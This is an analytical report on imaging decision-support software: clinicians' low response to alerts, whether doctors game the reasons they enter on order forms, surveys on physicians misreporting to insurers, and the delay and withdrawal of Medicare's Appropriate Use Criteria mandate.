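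Imaging alerts seem to persuade clinicians less than other kinds. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, a 2026 study of 96 types of alert, found that 14.65% of alerts led to action. Many of them concerned preventive care, screening or vaccination. Such alerts generally remind a clinician to add something useful, whereas a scan alert asks the clinician to give up something already chosen. Scan alerts were therefore likely to have a lower rate, but a fifteenth of the general rate is still very low.

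### How long ordering took in the demonstration

The Washington figures cover only the alert, not the time clinicians spent picking a reason for the scan from a list. The best source for that is a questionnaire that RAND gave to clinicians in its focus groups. The 58 who answered said that an order took them an average of 3.9 minutes a year before the demonstration and 7.2 minutes at the time of the focus group.

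These times are recollections, and they don't fit together well. The same clinicians estimated that, with the software giving advice, an order took 3.6 minutes if they left it unchanged and 6.0 minutes if they changed it. The average across all orders should lie between those two numbers, but their estimate was 7.2 minutes. Individual answers also varied widely, especially in one group of 16, where the average was 9.2 minutes and the standard deviation 13.8. A few very long estimates must have raised the averages, but the median also rose by three minutes, so the complaint was not confined to a few people.

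Taken at face value, the questionnaire implies that clinicians spent far more extra time per changed order than in Washington. An extra 3.3 minutes on each of 1,000 orders comes to 55 hours. Clinicians changed or cancelled about seven of those orders after an inappropriate or uncertain rating, so the extra time was nearly eight hours per changed order. The true figure was surely lower, since people tend to overestimate delays that annoy them. Some of the time also went into the electronic form itself, which replaced paper requests that patients used to carry to the radiology department. Clinicians thought the form reduced lost information and phone calls.

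Clinicians told Timbie and colleagues that a three-minute delay with each patient adds up over a session, so later patients wait a long time. A geriatrician, whose patients have several conditions each, found the extra work especially disruptive. Another clinician recalled sitting "for minutes and minutes" trying to answer the software's questions truthfully while a critically ill patient needed an immediate scan.

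### Advice that came too late

Only two of the 97 focus group participants said that the guidelines were useful or helpful. On the questionnaire, 48% of general practitioners and other generalists agreed that the guidelines were useful to their practice, as did 42% of medical specialists and 22% of surgical specialists. The focus groups were probably more negative because people tend to volunteer grievances in group discussions. Among the generalists, 23% said they learned a lot from the guidelines, but none of the surgeons did. Most respondents in every specialty thought that their colleagues already ordered scans much as the guidelines advised.

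Many clinicians had never looked at the guidelines behind the ratings, some because they hadn't noticed the link and others because they hadn't clicked it. One who did click found eight pages, mostly summarizing research. Another opened the American College of Radiology's criteria for stroke and related diseases and counted 11 pages of scenarios and 10 pages of literature. Both thought the documents were useless during a patient visit.

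Several clinicians complained to RAND that the score came last, when they had already made up their minds and had no time to go back. One generalist called the software "an approval or disapproval exercise". This doctor wanted to enter a patient's age, symptoms and history and get back the best test, or a sequence of steps, such as two weeks of waiting and two of physical therapy before any MRI for back pain.

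Clinicians were also annoyed when the system did not rate an order, because they had filled in the form for nothing. A generalist blamed the rules for starting from a procedure, such as a head CT, and listing its indications, when doctors start from a problem, such as back pain. Specialists said some rules left out facts they considered essential. A cardiology form, for example, did not include whether the patient could exercise, which cardiologists' own guidelines use to choose a heart test.

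The software cannot score a reason that the clinician types in. *Impact of predictive text clinical decision support on imaging* examined 17,355 orders over six months in an emergency department that addressed this by adding an AI module that suggests matching reasons from the list. That should reduce the number of unrated orders, but the advice would still come after the doctor has picked a scan.

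The ratings sometimes led generalists to pass an order to a specialist instead of improving it. A few said they now referred patients to specialists to avoid "getting dinged" for an inappropriate order. One admitted leaving the scan to the neurologist, who would then get the blame for ordering it. Some generalists believed specialists ordered more scans than generalists did. If they were right, a referral would keep a doubtful order out of the generalist's log but might lead to more imaging for the patient.

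Several clinicians liked the idea of such software but disliked this version, and one thought that knowing an order would be rated made ordering slightly more careful. Those who had hoped to learn from the software were the most disappointed, because they learned nothing from a label of "inappropriate" without a reason.

### Why emergency clinicians skip a rule they believe in

Emergency clinicians skip decision tools even for lung clots, where the Wells score is well tested. The demonstration's clinicians could reasonably object that many of the criteria were weak or missing, but that objection doesn't apply to the Wells score. Richardson cites a review of studies in which using the score cut CT scans by 25% without more missed clots. In a survey of 231 emergency providers by Goehler, Moore and colleagues (2019), respondents identified the lung-clot CT as overused.

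Richardson asked 12 of them why, in interviews of 30 minutes to an hour at two large academic hospitals in New York in 2019. All had used their hospital's lung-clot tool. It began with a box asking whether the clinician was considering a clot. Anyone who answered yes went on to a Wells score calculator, and for low-risk patients the tool then offered only the D-dimer test. Clinicians could dismiss the tool at any point and order whatever scan they thought best.

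Most said the tool was no use to them because they already took the Wells criteria into account. One did the scoring "in my head". Richardson doubts that doctors can do this reliably, since the rule has seven elements with different weights. Doctors who misremember a rule will also see no need for a reminder. In a survey about the simpler Ottawa Ankle Rule, 89.6% of clinicians said they always or mostly used it where it applied, but only 30.9% could correctly pick out its four components.

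The clinicians also feared missing a clot, mostly because it could lead to a quality review by their department or a lawsuit. They thought the clots they might miss were usually minor. One put the acceptable chance of a missed clot at 0%. Yet only one of the 12 knew of any emergency clinician who had been sued over a missed clot, and several volunteered that following the rule was safe. Since knowing the evidence had not removed their fear, an alert that repeats the evidence is unlikely to remove it.

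Time pressure was harder to interpret. One clinician said time mattered most to emergency staff, and several preferred a shorter checklist called PERC, which can rule out a clot only in patients already at low risk. But when Richardson asked clinicians why they dismissed the tool, they cited its low usefulness more than the extra clicks. Making the tool faster might therefore change less than their complaints about time suggest.

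Some of the resistance had medical grounds. The Wells score leaves out smoking and the contraceptive pill, which both raise the risk of a clot. Richardson mentions a study in which 39% of the patients scanned against the guidelines had a risk factor that the usual rules omit. Other clinicians misunderstood what the rule was for. A positive scan is more likely to be a false alarm in a patient who was very unlikely to have a clot, but one clinician thought prior risk made no difference because the CT would show whether there was a clot.

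Trainees and patients also influenced orders. A senior doctor might think a blood test was enough and still let a trainee or physician assistant order the CT, partly because trainees learn restraint from seeing enough negative scans. Patients expected scans, and one clinician complained that emergency medicine had become "all about customer service". Medson and colleagues describe another motive, which was to get a scan sooner. At their hospital, a chest CT could take up to three hours, but a request that mentioned a possible lung clot moved up the queue and was done within one. A doctor in a crowded department could therefore save a patient two hours by mentioning a possible clot.

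Interviews with twelve clinicians in one city cannot show how common each motive is. Richardson stopped when the last interview brought up nothing new, which suggests that the list of motives is fairly complete for those hospitals, although clinicians at small community hospitals may have others. The explanations match what doctors told RAND and what earlier surveys of overtesting found. Very few of the explanations involve failing to notice the alert.

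### What patients noticed

RAND held two focus groups with 13 Medicare patients in the demonstration who had recently had one of the scans. None knew that software had rated their scan. They believed their doctor had decided on it, sometimes together with them. Nobody had waited for approval, and several had their scan within days.

Some clinicians had hoped the software would help them refuse a scan. One specialist said that if a patient demanded an MRI for a headache, national guidelines on the screen would give the doctor "a leg to stand on". Others found this unrealistic, because the patient saw only a doctor struggling with another form. Patients also trusted scans a great deal. One with back pain recalled being told that an MRI "would tell everything".

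Yet some of the patients were open to discussing fewer scans. Several worried about the radiation from repeated CTs and could not get an answer. One, who had a CT every three months, asked whether the effects were cumulative, and the nurse said yes without elaborating. Another thought her MRI had been unnecessary and changed doctors. Alerts shown only to clinicians do not address these concerns.

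This system never refused anyone a scan, so the patients' contentment with it doesn't show that they would accept one that did. Timbie and colleagues thought patients might resist if they felt a computer was denying them a scan they had come to believe was right.

### Tired of alerts, or never interested

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, which implies that clinicians override alerts more often over time. A high override rate alone does not support this explanation, because clinicians who disagreed with the advice from the first day would produce the same rate.

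Suppose clinicians at one hospital change an order in response to 2.5% of alerts in the first quarter, 1% in the second, and 0.25% in each of the last two, while clinicians at another hospital do so for 1% of alerts every quarter. If each hospital shows the same number of alerts per quarter, both will report that 1% of the year's alerts changed an order. Alert fatigue would explain the first hospital's result but not the second's. The Washington study reports its 1% for the whole year, so it is consistent with either pattern.

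The few imaging studies that followed clinicians over time give little sign that their response to alerts declined. Doyle and colleagues found that Aurora's alerts had a fairly steady effect over four quarters, although clinicians there saw few alerts. In the German trial, whose results covered 26 departments, few physicians changed requests that the software rated inappropriate, and some switched to a less appropriate test, according to Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support fails to reduce inappropriate imaging requests*. The trial found no notable difference in the number of requests, radiation exposure or costs. AuntMinnie's *CDSS fails to reduce inappropriate imaging orders* reports that every participating department chose to stop using the software when the trial ended. The departments may have grown tired of it or disliked it from the start.

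Fatigue can also set in during a single visit. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, a 2026 analysis of alerts urging clinicians to take patients off certain drugs, estimated a 0.69% chance that a clinician would act on an alert. The odds roughly halved with each further alert in the same visit. This is the clearest measurement of declining attention in this section, though it comes from outside imaging. Fatigue may not be the only reason for the decline, because visits with many alerts tend to involve complicated patients, for whom a clinician may have good reason to leave the drugs alone. Repetition also cannot explain most of the inaction, because the overall chance of action was already below 1%.

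Clinicians see scan alerts alongside many others. The study of 96 alert types found that clinicians saw an average of 6.5 alerts per visit. Those who have been dismissing other alerts for years might ignore a scan alert on its first day because they are tired of alerts in general. The imaging log would not record this decline in attention, since it happened before the log began.

Measuring fatigue properly would mean following each clinician from the first alert onwards, with different clinicians starting at different dates so that seasonal and national trends can be separated from the effect of repeated alerts. Even then, a falling response rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose a tenth of the orders that trigger an alert come from clinicians who didn't know the guideline. They change those orders, remember the rule and stop placing such orders. The remaining alerts go to clinicians who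 know the guideline and disagree with it, so the response rate drops from 10% to almost nothing. Fatigue could produce the same drop, but here it happened because clinicians learned the guideline. To distinguish learning from fatigue, a researcher would also have to check whether the number of alerts per clinician had fallen.

The number of alerts is a crude measure of their burden. *The Burden of a Highly Targeted Alert* argues that totals can hide the burden of an alert that appears rarely but is very disruptive, and describes a hospital that used a broader measure to find one such alert and retire it. Washington's 12 seconds of loading may likewise have irritated clinicians as much as the number of alerts did.

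The evidence is thin, but it suggests that clinicians were more likely indifferent to the alerts from the start than worn down by them over time. The reasons they gave for overriding would apply even to the first alert: they had already decided, they thought they knew the rule, or they feared the consequences of a missed diagnosis. If they were indifferent from the start, showing fewer alerts will save them time without making the remaining ones more convincing.

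## Chart audits and a simple model: whether clinicians game the questions

When a clinician overrides an alert, the log records that they disagreed with the software. A clinician who expects an alert can also avoid it by entering a different reason for the scan, a practice called indication gaming, and the order then looks ordinary and well justified in the log. Doyle and colleagues give the example of a head CT. A doctor at Aurora who changed "headache" to "thunderclap headache" would have raised the scan's score from 3 to 9 and seen no alert. The patient would have had the same scan, but the trial's count of targeted scans would have been one lower.

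Widespread gaming would undermine most of the favorable evidence, because higher appropriateness scores and reductions in targeted scans depend on the reasons clinicians enter. It could also harm patients, because radiologists use the entered reason when they read the scan. A false entry of "thunderclap headache" sends the radiologist looking for a bleed. Both RAND and Chepelev et al. suspected that clinicians had learned which reasons earn a good score, but neither could check the entries against patients' actual conditions.

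### Entries checked against the laboratory

To detect a false entry, a researcher needs an independent record of the correct answer. *Examining clinical decision support integrity* (Gupta and Raja, 2014) used the Brigham laboratory's records of the D-dimer blood test. Doctors in the hospital's emergency department had to type in the patient's D-dimer result when they ordered a CT for a suspected lung clot. If the patient's Wells score was low, the software let the order proceed when the entered result was elevated and advised against the scan when it was normal. If there was no result, the software recommended ordering the test or waiting for it.

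Of 1,296 patients with such orders in 2011, 1,175 (90.7%) had accurate entries. In 55 cases (4.2%), a wrong entry prevented an alert. Ridley reports in *Study finds docs aren't 'gaming' decision-support software* that 15 of these entries recorded the result as elevated after the laboratory had reported it as normal. The other 40 recorded the test as not ordered, although the laboratory had returned a normal result. Doctors went ahead with 34 of the 55 scans, and none showed a clot.

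The study could not establish whether doctors gave wrong answers on purpose, although Ridley's headline clears them, and its figures support both readings. Doctors cancelled 21 of the 55 scans, which they would hardly have done if they had lied to get them. Those who said there was no test would still have seen a recommendation to order one, so they gained little. But none of the other 66 errors affected the doctors' work, so every error that made a difference went in the doctor's favor, whereas careless typing should sometimes bring an unwanted alert. However, doctors have a reason to correct mistakes that trigger alerts and never notice those that prevent them, so honest mistakes could leave the same lopsided pattern.

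The 4.2% also understates the temptation, because doctors probably had no reason to lie about most of the 1,296 patients. The software would have advised against the scan only if the patient had a low Wells score and a normal blood test. If, for example, that was true of 200 orders, the 55 suspicious entries would be 28% of the orders in which a false entry could help, and the 15 false "elevated" results would be about 8%.

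The D-dimer result is also among the hardest entries to falsify, because anyone can look it up in the laboratory's records. The doctor's own opinion, which is worth three points on the Wells score, can't be checked this way, and Medson and colleagues showed that it often decides whether a scan follows the rule. A doctor who exaggerates that opinion can get the scan without writing anything an auditor could call false.

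### Entries checked against doctors' notes

Other audits have compared the order with the doctor's own note. In the Brigham's ankle X-ray trial, Tajmir and colleagues looked for gaming in a random sample of 158 charts from the group with alerts. The note contradicted the order in 1.3% of visits, or about two charts, and in none of the control group's visits. But the note confirmed the order in only 10.7% of visits, and in the remaining 88% it left out the facts the auditor needed. About one in nine of the visits the auditor could check contained a contradiction, though a rate based on two charts means little.

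*Can Automated Retrieval of Data from Emergency Department Physician Notes* studied 666 emergency visits in which a patient with a headache had a head CT. It used language-processing software to help compare notes with orders, but only for the 154 visits in which the doctor had signed the patient's history before ordering the scan. The order conflicted with the history in three of them. In one, the doctor had picked a symptom that the note recorded as absent. The other conflicts were artifacts, such as a form that offered only "nausea and vomiting" for a patient with nausea alone.

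A third audit found far more disagreement. Radiology Business' *Compared with clinician notes, EHR-based imaging orders are incomplete* describes a study by Lacson and colleagues in which four radiologists reviewed 139 orders for lower-back MRI and 176 for abdominal CT. They judged 42% of the entered reasons discordant with the notes and 81% incomplete. The 42% is probably so much higher than the headache study's three in 154 because the radiologists judged whether the order gave a fair account of the patient, while the headache study looked for direct contradictions.

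Neither figure measures gaming, because neither study checked whether the errors raised the order's score. Kalra and colleagues warn that such mismatches could come from mistakes in the record, a complicated patient or a patient's demands rather than bad intent. The headache study also found errors that made the order look less justified. Two physicians judged 56.5% of the CTs appropriate from the entered reasons alone, and 79.2% when they also considered the notes. In nearly a quarter of visits, then, the doctor had left out facts that justified the scan, which someone trying to game the score would have entered.

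### Aurora's two tests

Doyle and colleagues tested for gaming by comparing clinicians who saw alerts with a control group who never saw one, rather than by auditing charts. If the first group had learned to choose better-scoring reasons, their mix of reasons should have diverged from the control group's. The two mixes did not differ significantly (p = 0.56). Without gaming, differences at least this large would appear by chance more than half the time.

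The test compared the whole distribution of reasons, so it would probably have missed gaming on the scale that matters. The alerts reduced targeted scans by 1.12 per clinician, out of about 108 high-cost scans a year. Even if clinicians had still ordered all of those scans under a better-sounding reason, only about 1% of high-cost orders would have carried a changed reason, spread across many indications. A more sensitive test would take pairs of similar reasons, such as "headache" and "thunderclap headache", and check whether the alert group used the high-scoring one more often.

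The researchers also tested whether orders had moved to people who would not trigger an alert, and found no sign that they had. They checked whether patients went to control clinicians instead, whether control clinicians placed orders for colleagues who saw alerts, and whether nurses and other staff placed more of the orders.

Doyle and colleagues say their result agrees with earlier studies. One of the five they cite, RAND's evaluation of the Medicare demonstration, is weak support because RAND could not rule out gaming. Gaming would leave the total number of high-cost scans unchanged, but the trial's estimate of that total was too imprecise to show whether it changed. Doyle and colleagues accept that part of the 6% decline they found may have been due to gaming.

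### A model of the choice

Audits have found few outright false entries. But Aurora's alerts and both of the Brigham's tools were soft stops, so a clinician who disagreed could proceed without entering anything false. A small model shows why that matters.

Suppose a clinician wants a scan that the software advises against. Let *B* be the scan's value to the clinician, including the benefit to the patient and the clinician's own reassurance. Let *o* be the burden of overriding the advice, and let *m* be the burden of misreporting, which includes the time spent finding a better reason, the discomfort of writing something false and the risk of getting caught. The clinician can drop the scan and gain nothing, override and gain *B* − *o*, or misreport and gain *B* − *m*. Misreporting is the best choice only if *m* is smaller than both *o* and *B*.

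Suppose the software advises against 100 orders. Clinicians would give up at most 1 minute of their time to get the scan in 20 of these orders, 10 minutes in 50 and 60 minutes in 30. In each group, half of the clinicians find misreporting as bad as losing 5 minutes, and the other half dislike it so much that they find it as bad as losing 100.

| Type of gate | Cost of overriding | Scans dropped | Overrides | Misreports |
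|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft stop with one click | 15 seconds | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Soft stop with a written justification | 3 minutes | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Hard stop that a phone call can lift | 30 minutes | 45 | 15 | 40 |

In the model, nobody misreports at either soft stop because overriding is less trouble, although half of the clinicians would misreport to avoid 5 minutes of trouble. At the hard stop, 40 of the 100 orders go through under a false reason. The hospital's log would show scans against advice falling by 85%, from 100 to 15, when they had really fallen by 45%.

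The hard stop also treats similar patients differently. In the 50 orders where the scan is worth 10 minutes, the patient gets it only if the doctor is willing to misreport.

These numbers are invented, and no imaging study has tested the model directly. Still, it suggests that clinicians in the audits seldom gamed the software partly because they could easily override it. One comparison supports this inference. Yan and colleagues studied the Brigham's lung-clot tool over a period that included Gupta and Raja's year, and found that nearly 20% of scans went against its advice. Doctors there overrode the tool several times as often as they made a suspicious entry.

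The model also predicts some gaming at soft stops that these audits would miss. When two reasons are both defensible, picking the one with the higher score takes no longer than picking the other and spares the clinician an alert.

### What doctors tell insurers

Insurers' rules are a better place to test the model, because a refusal there can leave the patient with the bill and an appeal can take hours. *Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients* (Wynia, 2000) reports a 1998 survey of a random national sample of US physicians, of whom 720 (64%) replied. Of those who replied, 39% said they had used at least one of three tactics "sometimes" or more often in the previous year: exaggerating how ill a patient was, changing the billing diagnosis, or reporting signs or symptoms that the patient did not have.

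This 39% isn't comparable to Gupta and Raja's 4.2%, because the first is a share of physicians and the second a share of orders. A physician who misreports one case in a hundred counts in full toward the 39%. The tactics also varied in seriousness. According to Relias Media's *Study: MDs misrepresent symptoms for payment*, 28% had exaggerated severity, mostly to keep a patient from an early discharge, 24% had changed a diagnosis code, and 10% had invented symptoms. The survey shows that many physicians will misreport facts to get past an insurer's restrictions, but not how often they do so for a scan.

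Relias Media also describes a 2004 study by Rachel Werner and colleagues that comes close to testing the model. In that study, 11% of physicians supported misrepresenting symptoms to get treatment covered. Support was higher when the illness was serious, when an appeal would take hours instead of minutes, and when the appeal was unlikely to succeed. These results fit the model, because a serious illness raises *B*, a long appeal raises *o*, and a poor chance of success makes an honest appeal worth less. But the physicians were giving opinions, and they may have acted differently in their own practices.

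One result in Wynia's survey does not fit the model. Physicians who worried more about prosecution for fraud should face a higher *m* and misreport less, yet worry made no difference (P = .34). Perhaps even the worried physicians thought they were very unlikely to get caught. Or perhaps bending the rules made physicians worry, which hid any deterrent effect. A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations. Other factors mattered more. Physicians who thought gaming necessary for good care had 3.67 times the odds of doing it, and those whose patients had asked them to deceive an insurer had 2.44 times the odds. California Healthline's *PHYSICIANS: One-Third Lie to Insurers to Help Patients* reports that 37% of the physicians got such requests at least sometimes. Wynia's team, quoted by the family physicians' association AAFP, thought the physicians might see the tactic as "an indirect,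 or covert, form of patient advocacy".

*Managed Care: Can lying be good medicine?* (Lowes, 2002) reports a lower figure from a 2002 survey, in which 21% of doctors said they had ever exaggerated or misstated a diagnosis to get something authorized. Asking about "ever" should give a higher figure than asking about "in the last year", so the two surveys can't both be precise. Wording probably matters a great deal in a question about lying.

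One doctor who answered Lowes was in Alabama and wanted a head CT for a 73-year-old man who had been treated for brain cancer and had become confused and dizzy. A hospital clerk said Medicare would not pay for a CT on those symptoms. After 45 minutes the clerk mentioned that "headache" would get the scan approved, and they settled on that. The doctor told Lowes that it felt "real crummy". Reporting the true symptoms had failed, and the clerk's hint made it easy to report a false one. The scan was also plainly reasonable, so the lie corrected a wrong refusal.

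Transplant waiting lists are an extreme case, because the patient's life may depend on the score and doctors cannot override the list. German liver patients move up the list according to laboratory values that reflect how ill they are, and recent dialysis raises their position. In 2012 it emerged that staff at the university hospital in Göttingen had reported dialysis that patients had not received. A court acquitted the surgeon charged in the case in 2015 because such false reports were not a crime when they were made, though parliament had since made them one. The case shows that some doctors will falsify even a checkable medical fact when the benefit is large enough and they have no honest way to appeal, but one hospital cannot show how common the practice was.

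### A game between the rule-maker and the applicant

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant knows the rule and can change his details before submitting them. The cost depends on the change, and he makes a change that gets him accepted if acceptance is worth more to him than the cost. Jury wants its decisions to be correct for his original details. Contestant could be a loan applicant, a job seeker, a doctor filling in an order form, or someone giving a language model false details.

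A rule that works well on honest data can therefore fail once people respond to it, so Jury should choose its rule with that response in mind. Suppose a hospital allows a lung-clot CT only for patients with more than 4 Wells points, and every doctor is willing to add up to 1.5 points that the patient doesn't have. Patients with 3 points will then get scans. If the hospital raises the limit to 5.5, doctors can still get scans for all patients who really have more than 4 points, but not for anyone else.

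That solution works only if everyone exaggerates, because a doctor who truthfully reports 5 points is now refused a scan the rule was supposed to allow. Hardt and colleagues assume that Contestant always plays the best response, but more than nine in ten of the Brigham's entries were accurate, so a stricter limit there would mostly have punished honest doctors. The theory also assumes that Jury could get the correct answer from the true details. In the Alabama case the true details led to the wrong answer, and a system that prevented every false entry would also have prevented that scan.

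Finding the best rule is also computationally hard. Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods that come close to the best possible accuracy when the burden of misreporting takes certain forms, but in general the problem is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a similar assumption, no fast method can find even a local optimum, a rule that no small adjustment would improve. Hospitals with a few dozen rules for common scans don't face that difficulty, but they lack a good estimate of how much of a burden misreporting is for a doctor, and the audits cannot supply one.

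### Fixing the form, and what each fix costs

The most direct remedy is to stop asking clinicians for facts the hospital already has. Gupta and Raja suggest that the software take these facts from the patient's record. This is easy for a laboratory result, and it would have prevented at least the 15 false "elevated" entries.

Symptoms are harder to get from the record, because doctors often order the scan before they write the note. In the headache study, only 23% of visits had a signed history when the doctor placed the order, and only 39% had even a draft of any relevant section. The language-processing software rarely reported facts that weren't in the note, but it missed about a third of the relevant facts that were. A missed warning sign could give a justified scan a red score. Reading the record would also give doctors a reason to put false statements in the note instead of on the order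 form, as some of Wynia's physicians did when they invented symptoms. Lowes points out that a false history in the chart can lead to a treatment error later. Reading the record might therefore do more harm than the false order forms it is meant to prevent.

Auditing works by raising *m*. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as the lever missing from the theory. The less often an auditor can prove misreporting, the larger the penalty must be. At the hard stop in the table, misreporting took the willing clinicians 5 minutes and the phone call took 30, so the threat of an audit would have to add the equivalent of more than 25 minutes to stop all of them. If the hospital audits 2% of orders and an audit always reveals a false entry, as it would with a laboratory result, the penalty must exceed 1,250 minutes, or about 21 hours, of the clinician's time. If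 the auditor can check only 12% of the audited charts, as in the ankle trial, the penalty must exceed about 174 hours. Few hospitals would impose that for a wrong reason on an order form, especially since Lacson and colleagues found disagreement with the notes in 42% of orders, most of it presumably innocent.

Doctors also resist this kind of scrutiny. *Challenges and insights from implementing clinical decision support systems for radiologic imaging* reports that physicians in the German trial asked whether the system would track their individual ordering. The researchers revised the protocol so that they could trace data to a department but not to a person. This made the trial acceptable, but it also meant nobody could have followed up a suspicious pattern of entries.

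A hospital can instead shorten the list of reasons, which Doyle and colleagues mention as a way to limit gaming but could not test. If "thunderclap headache" were not on the list, no one could claim it falsely, but a patient who really had one would get the score for an ordinary headache. The German trial shows how much a fixed list already leaves out. Three hospitals required doctors to choose from the list, and 48% of their nearly 129,000 requests still got no score. The fourth let doctors type their own reason, and only 6,767 of its 42,855 requests (15.8%) got a score, even though the researchers had trained users to pick the listed reason nearest to what they meant. The researchers dropped that hospital from the trial.

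That kind of training makes gaming harder to detect, because a doctor who picks the closest listed reason when the right one is missing leaves the same entry as a doctor who picks it for its score.

In the model, a less burdensome remedy is to keep the honest route easier than the dishonest one. If the hard stop's phone call took 4 minutes instead of 30, the clinicians willing to misreport for 5 minutes' trouble would call instead. No order in the example would carry a false reason, and honest doctors' patients would no longer do worse than others. Physicians in Werner's study were less inclined to lie when an appeal took minutes, which suggests that real doctors would respond in the same direction. The gate would be weaker, though, because 80 of the 100 scans would go ahead instead of 55.

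## The public record: how Medicare's mandate was delayed and withdrawn

A hospital can make its software easier or harder to override, but Medicare can refuse to pay for a scan. In 2014 Congress tied that power to the use of software by creating the Appropriate Use Criteria (AUC) program. Doctors would have to consult approved software before ordering an advanced scan for a Medicare patient, but could order the scan whatever the software advised. If a doctor skipped the consultation, Medicare would withhold payment from the radiologist and the facility that did the scan. CMS spent more than nine years trying to make the program work and never withheld a payment under it.

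### What the 2014 act required

MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, had recommended a narrower measure. *Improving payment accuracy and appropriate use of ancillary services* (2011) records the commission's 15–1 vote in favor of prior authorization only for practitioners who ordered substantially more advanced scans than their peers.

Congress chose to include all clinicians who order scans and to leave prior authorization for later. The provision was section 218(b) of the *Protecting Access to Medicare Act of 2014*, printed in the *Congressional Record*. The bill was meant mainly to postpone a cut in doctors' fees. The House took it up on March 27 under a procedure that allows little debate and no amendments, and the bill became law on April 1.

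According to Diagnostic Imaging, the ACR had helped write the provision and had its own software to offer, ACR Select. Imaging Technology News, covering an earlier draft, cited before-and-after comparisons from Minnesota and Massachusetts General as evidence that such software worked. The Medicare Imaging Demonstration, which would provide better evidence, had taken its last orders six months before the vote, but RAND's discouraging report on it came out seven months after the vote.

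The act had four parts, each with its own deadline. HFMA's *CY 2024 Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary Part I* (2023), written for hospital finance staff, describes what happened to each part.

| Part of the program | Deadline in the act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CMS establishes the criteria | November 2015 | CMS approved the first 11 organizations to write criteria in June 2016 |
| CMS names approved software | April 2016 | CMS approved six products, and nine more provisionally, in June 2017 |
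| Doctors consult the software and claims show that they did | January 2017 | Voluntary from July 2018, in testing from January 2020, never enforced |
| CMS identifies outliers, who then need prior authorization | Outliers from 2017, prior authorization from 2020 | CMS never identified any |

CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*, the agency's web page on the mandate, describes software that would report whether an order met the criteria, did not meet them, or had no applicable criterion. The doctor, or clinical staff acting under the doctor's direction, had to use the software when placing the order. Massachusetts General had already stopped letting assistants place low-scoring orders.

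Medicare would still pay for a scan the software rated inappropriate, according to NARHC's *New Medicare Mandate*, a guide for rural health clinics. The mandate was therefore a soft stop, which let doctors override the software's advice but used a payment rule to make sure they saw it.

As the only sanction for poor ordering, CMS was to identify doctors whose orders seldom met the criteria and, from 2020, require prior authorization for their scans. These doctors could make up no more than 5% of those who order scans, according to Zimmerman and Radensky, two lawyers who analyzed the act in 2014. In AuntMinnie's *Is there a silver lining to the 2014 SGR patch?*, one supporter called the threat "a huge incentive" for physicians to use the software.

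The plan to identify outliers would also have given clinicians an incentive to game the indications they entered or to keep doubtful orders unrated, as RAND had warned. CMS chose eight clinical areas in which to look for outliers, including headache, low back pain and suspected lung clots, but it never proposed a method for identifying them, so it is impossible to say whether the plan would have closed the loophole.

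### Nine years of postponement

Even before 2017, CMS could no longer meet that year's start date. It had decided to allow several sets of criteria instead of a single official one. In its first rule on the program, in 2015, it wrote that it expected different medical organizations to produce these sets and doctors to have a range of software to choose from. CMS had to write rules for approving both, and the first list of software appeared five months after doctors should have begun using it.

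In late 2017 CMS set a new date of January 2020. Until then, doctors and imaging providers could report consultations voluntarily. The first year of the mandate would be a test, in which Medicare would pay claims whether or not they included the right information. When COVID arrived, CMS extended the test. In *Reporting appropriate use criteria in claims for Medicare patients*, the American Medical Association (AMA) told doctors to expect enforcement in January 2022, but it also asked CMS for more delay.

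In July 2021, CMS praised the program while moving to postpone it again. The American College of Radiology's *CMS Promotes Appropriate Use Criteria Program* (2021) reported that the agency called it a tool against "overutilization, fraud, waste, or abuse" and proposed to start enforcement in January 2023 or the first January after the COVID emergency ended, whichever was later. That month, the House Appropriations Committee noted that the program had not moved beyond testing in more than seven years and asked CMS to examine it within 180 days, according to Radiology Business' *Lawmakers urge CMS to reexamine long-delayed imaging Appropriate Use Criteria program*.

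On July 7, 2022, CMS dropped the 2023 date for enforcing the criteria and set no new one. The American Hospital Association told hospitals about the delay in *CMS delays enforcement of Appropriate Use Criteria for advanced imaging* (2022). It took some of the credit, since it had been writing to CMS about the program for a year.

In a payment rule published in November 2023, CMS "paused" the program for reevaluation and rescinded its regulations, effective January 1, 2024. CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria for Advanced Diagnostic Imaging* (2024), a notice to billing staff, explained that the agency had "exhausted all reasonable options" for running the program as the act required. It told providers to stop putting consultation codes on their claims and told the contractors who process claims to remove the automated checks.

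CMS had to call this a pause because an agency cannot repeal a law. The 2014 requirement is still in law, but there are no rules to carry it out, and CMS has given no date for trying again. When CMS first proposed the change, AHRA, the imaging managers' association, told its members that CMS did not believe it could implement the law as written (*CMS Proposal Rescinds Appropriate Use Criteria (AUC) Regulations*, 2023).

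### Why CMS could not check the claims

For Medicare to pay for a scan, information had to travel through several hands:

1. The doctor or an assistant consults the software while placing the order.
2. The doctor's office sends the imaging facility the name of the software, its answer and the doctor's identification number.
3. The facility and the radiologist turn this into codes on their claims. CMS created 25 codes for software products and nine shorter ones to go with them.
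4. Medicare's computers check each claim as it arrives and refuse payment if the information is missing.

The doctor had the information but did not need to supply it to get paid. A doctor who ignored the software still collected the fee for the visit, while Medicare would refuse to pay for either performing or reading the scan, according to Harvard Medical School's *The Protecting Access to Medicare Act* (2019). Radiologists who received an order without the codes would have had to turn the patient away, telephone the doctor's office, do the scan unpaid, or fill in a plausible code. Most of the work of chasing missing information would have fallen on people who had no say in the order, and guessed codes would have spoiled the data CMS needed to find outliers.

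Zimmerman and Radensky had seen in 2014 that the act would make those who perform scans police those who order them. Ten years later, the law firm Reed Smith called this "upside down logic" in *CMS puts final nail in the coffin of Medicare advanced diagnostic imaging*. The firm blames CMS's design, which is a little unfair, because in the act Congress had barred Medicare from paying unless the claim included the information.

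CMS's main explanation was that it could not reliably tell which claims the rule applied to. The act covered scans in doctors' offices, hospital outpatient departments, surgical centers and independent testing facilities that bill under certain payment systems, and it exempted emergencies and inpatients. But a small rural hospital outside the covered payment systems might scan a patient, and a radiologist in a covered office might read the images. HFMA reports that CMS called this "not uncommon", and the claims system could not sort such cases automatically.

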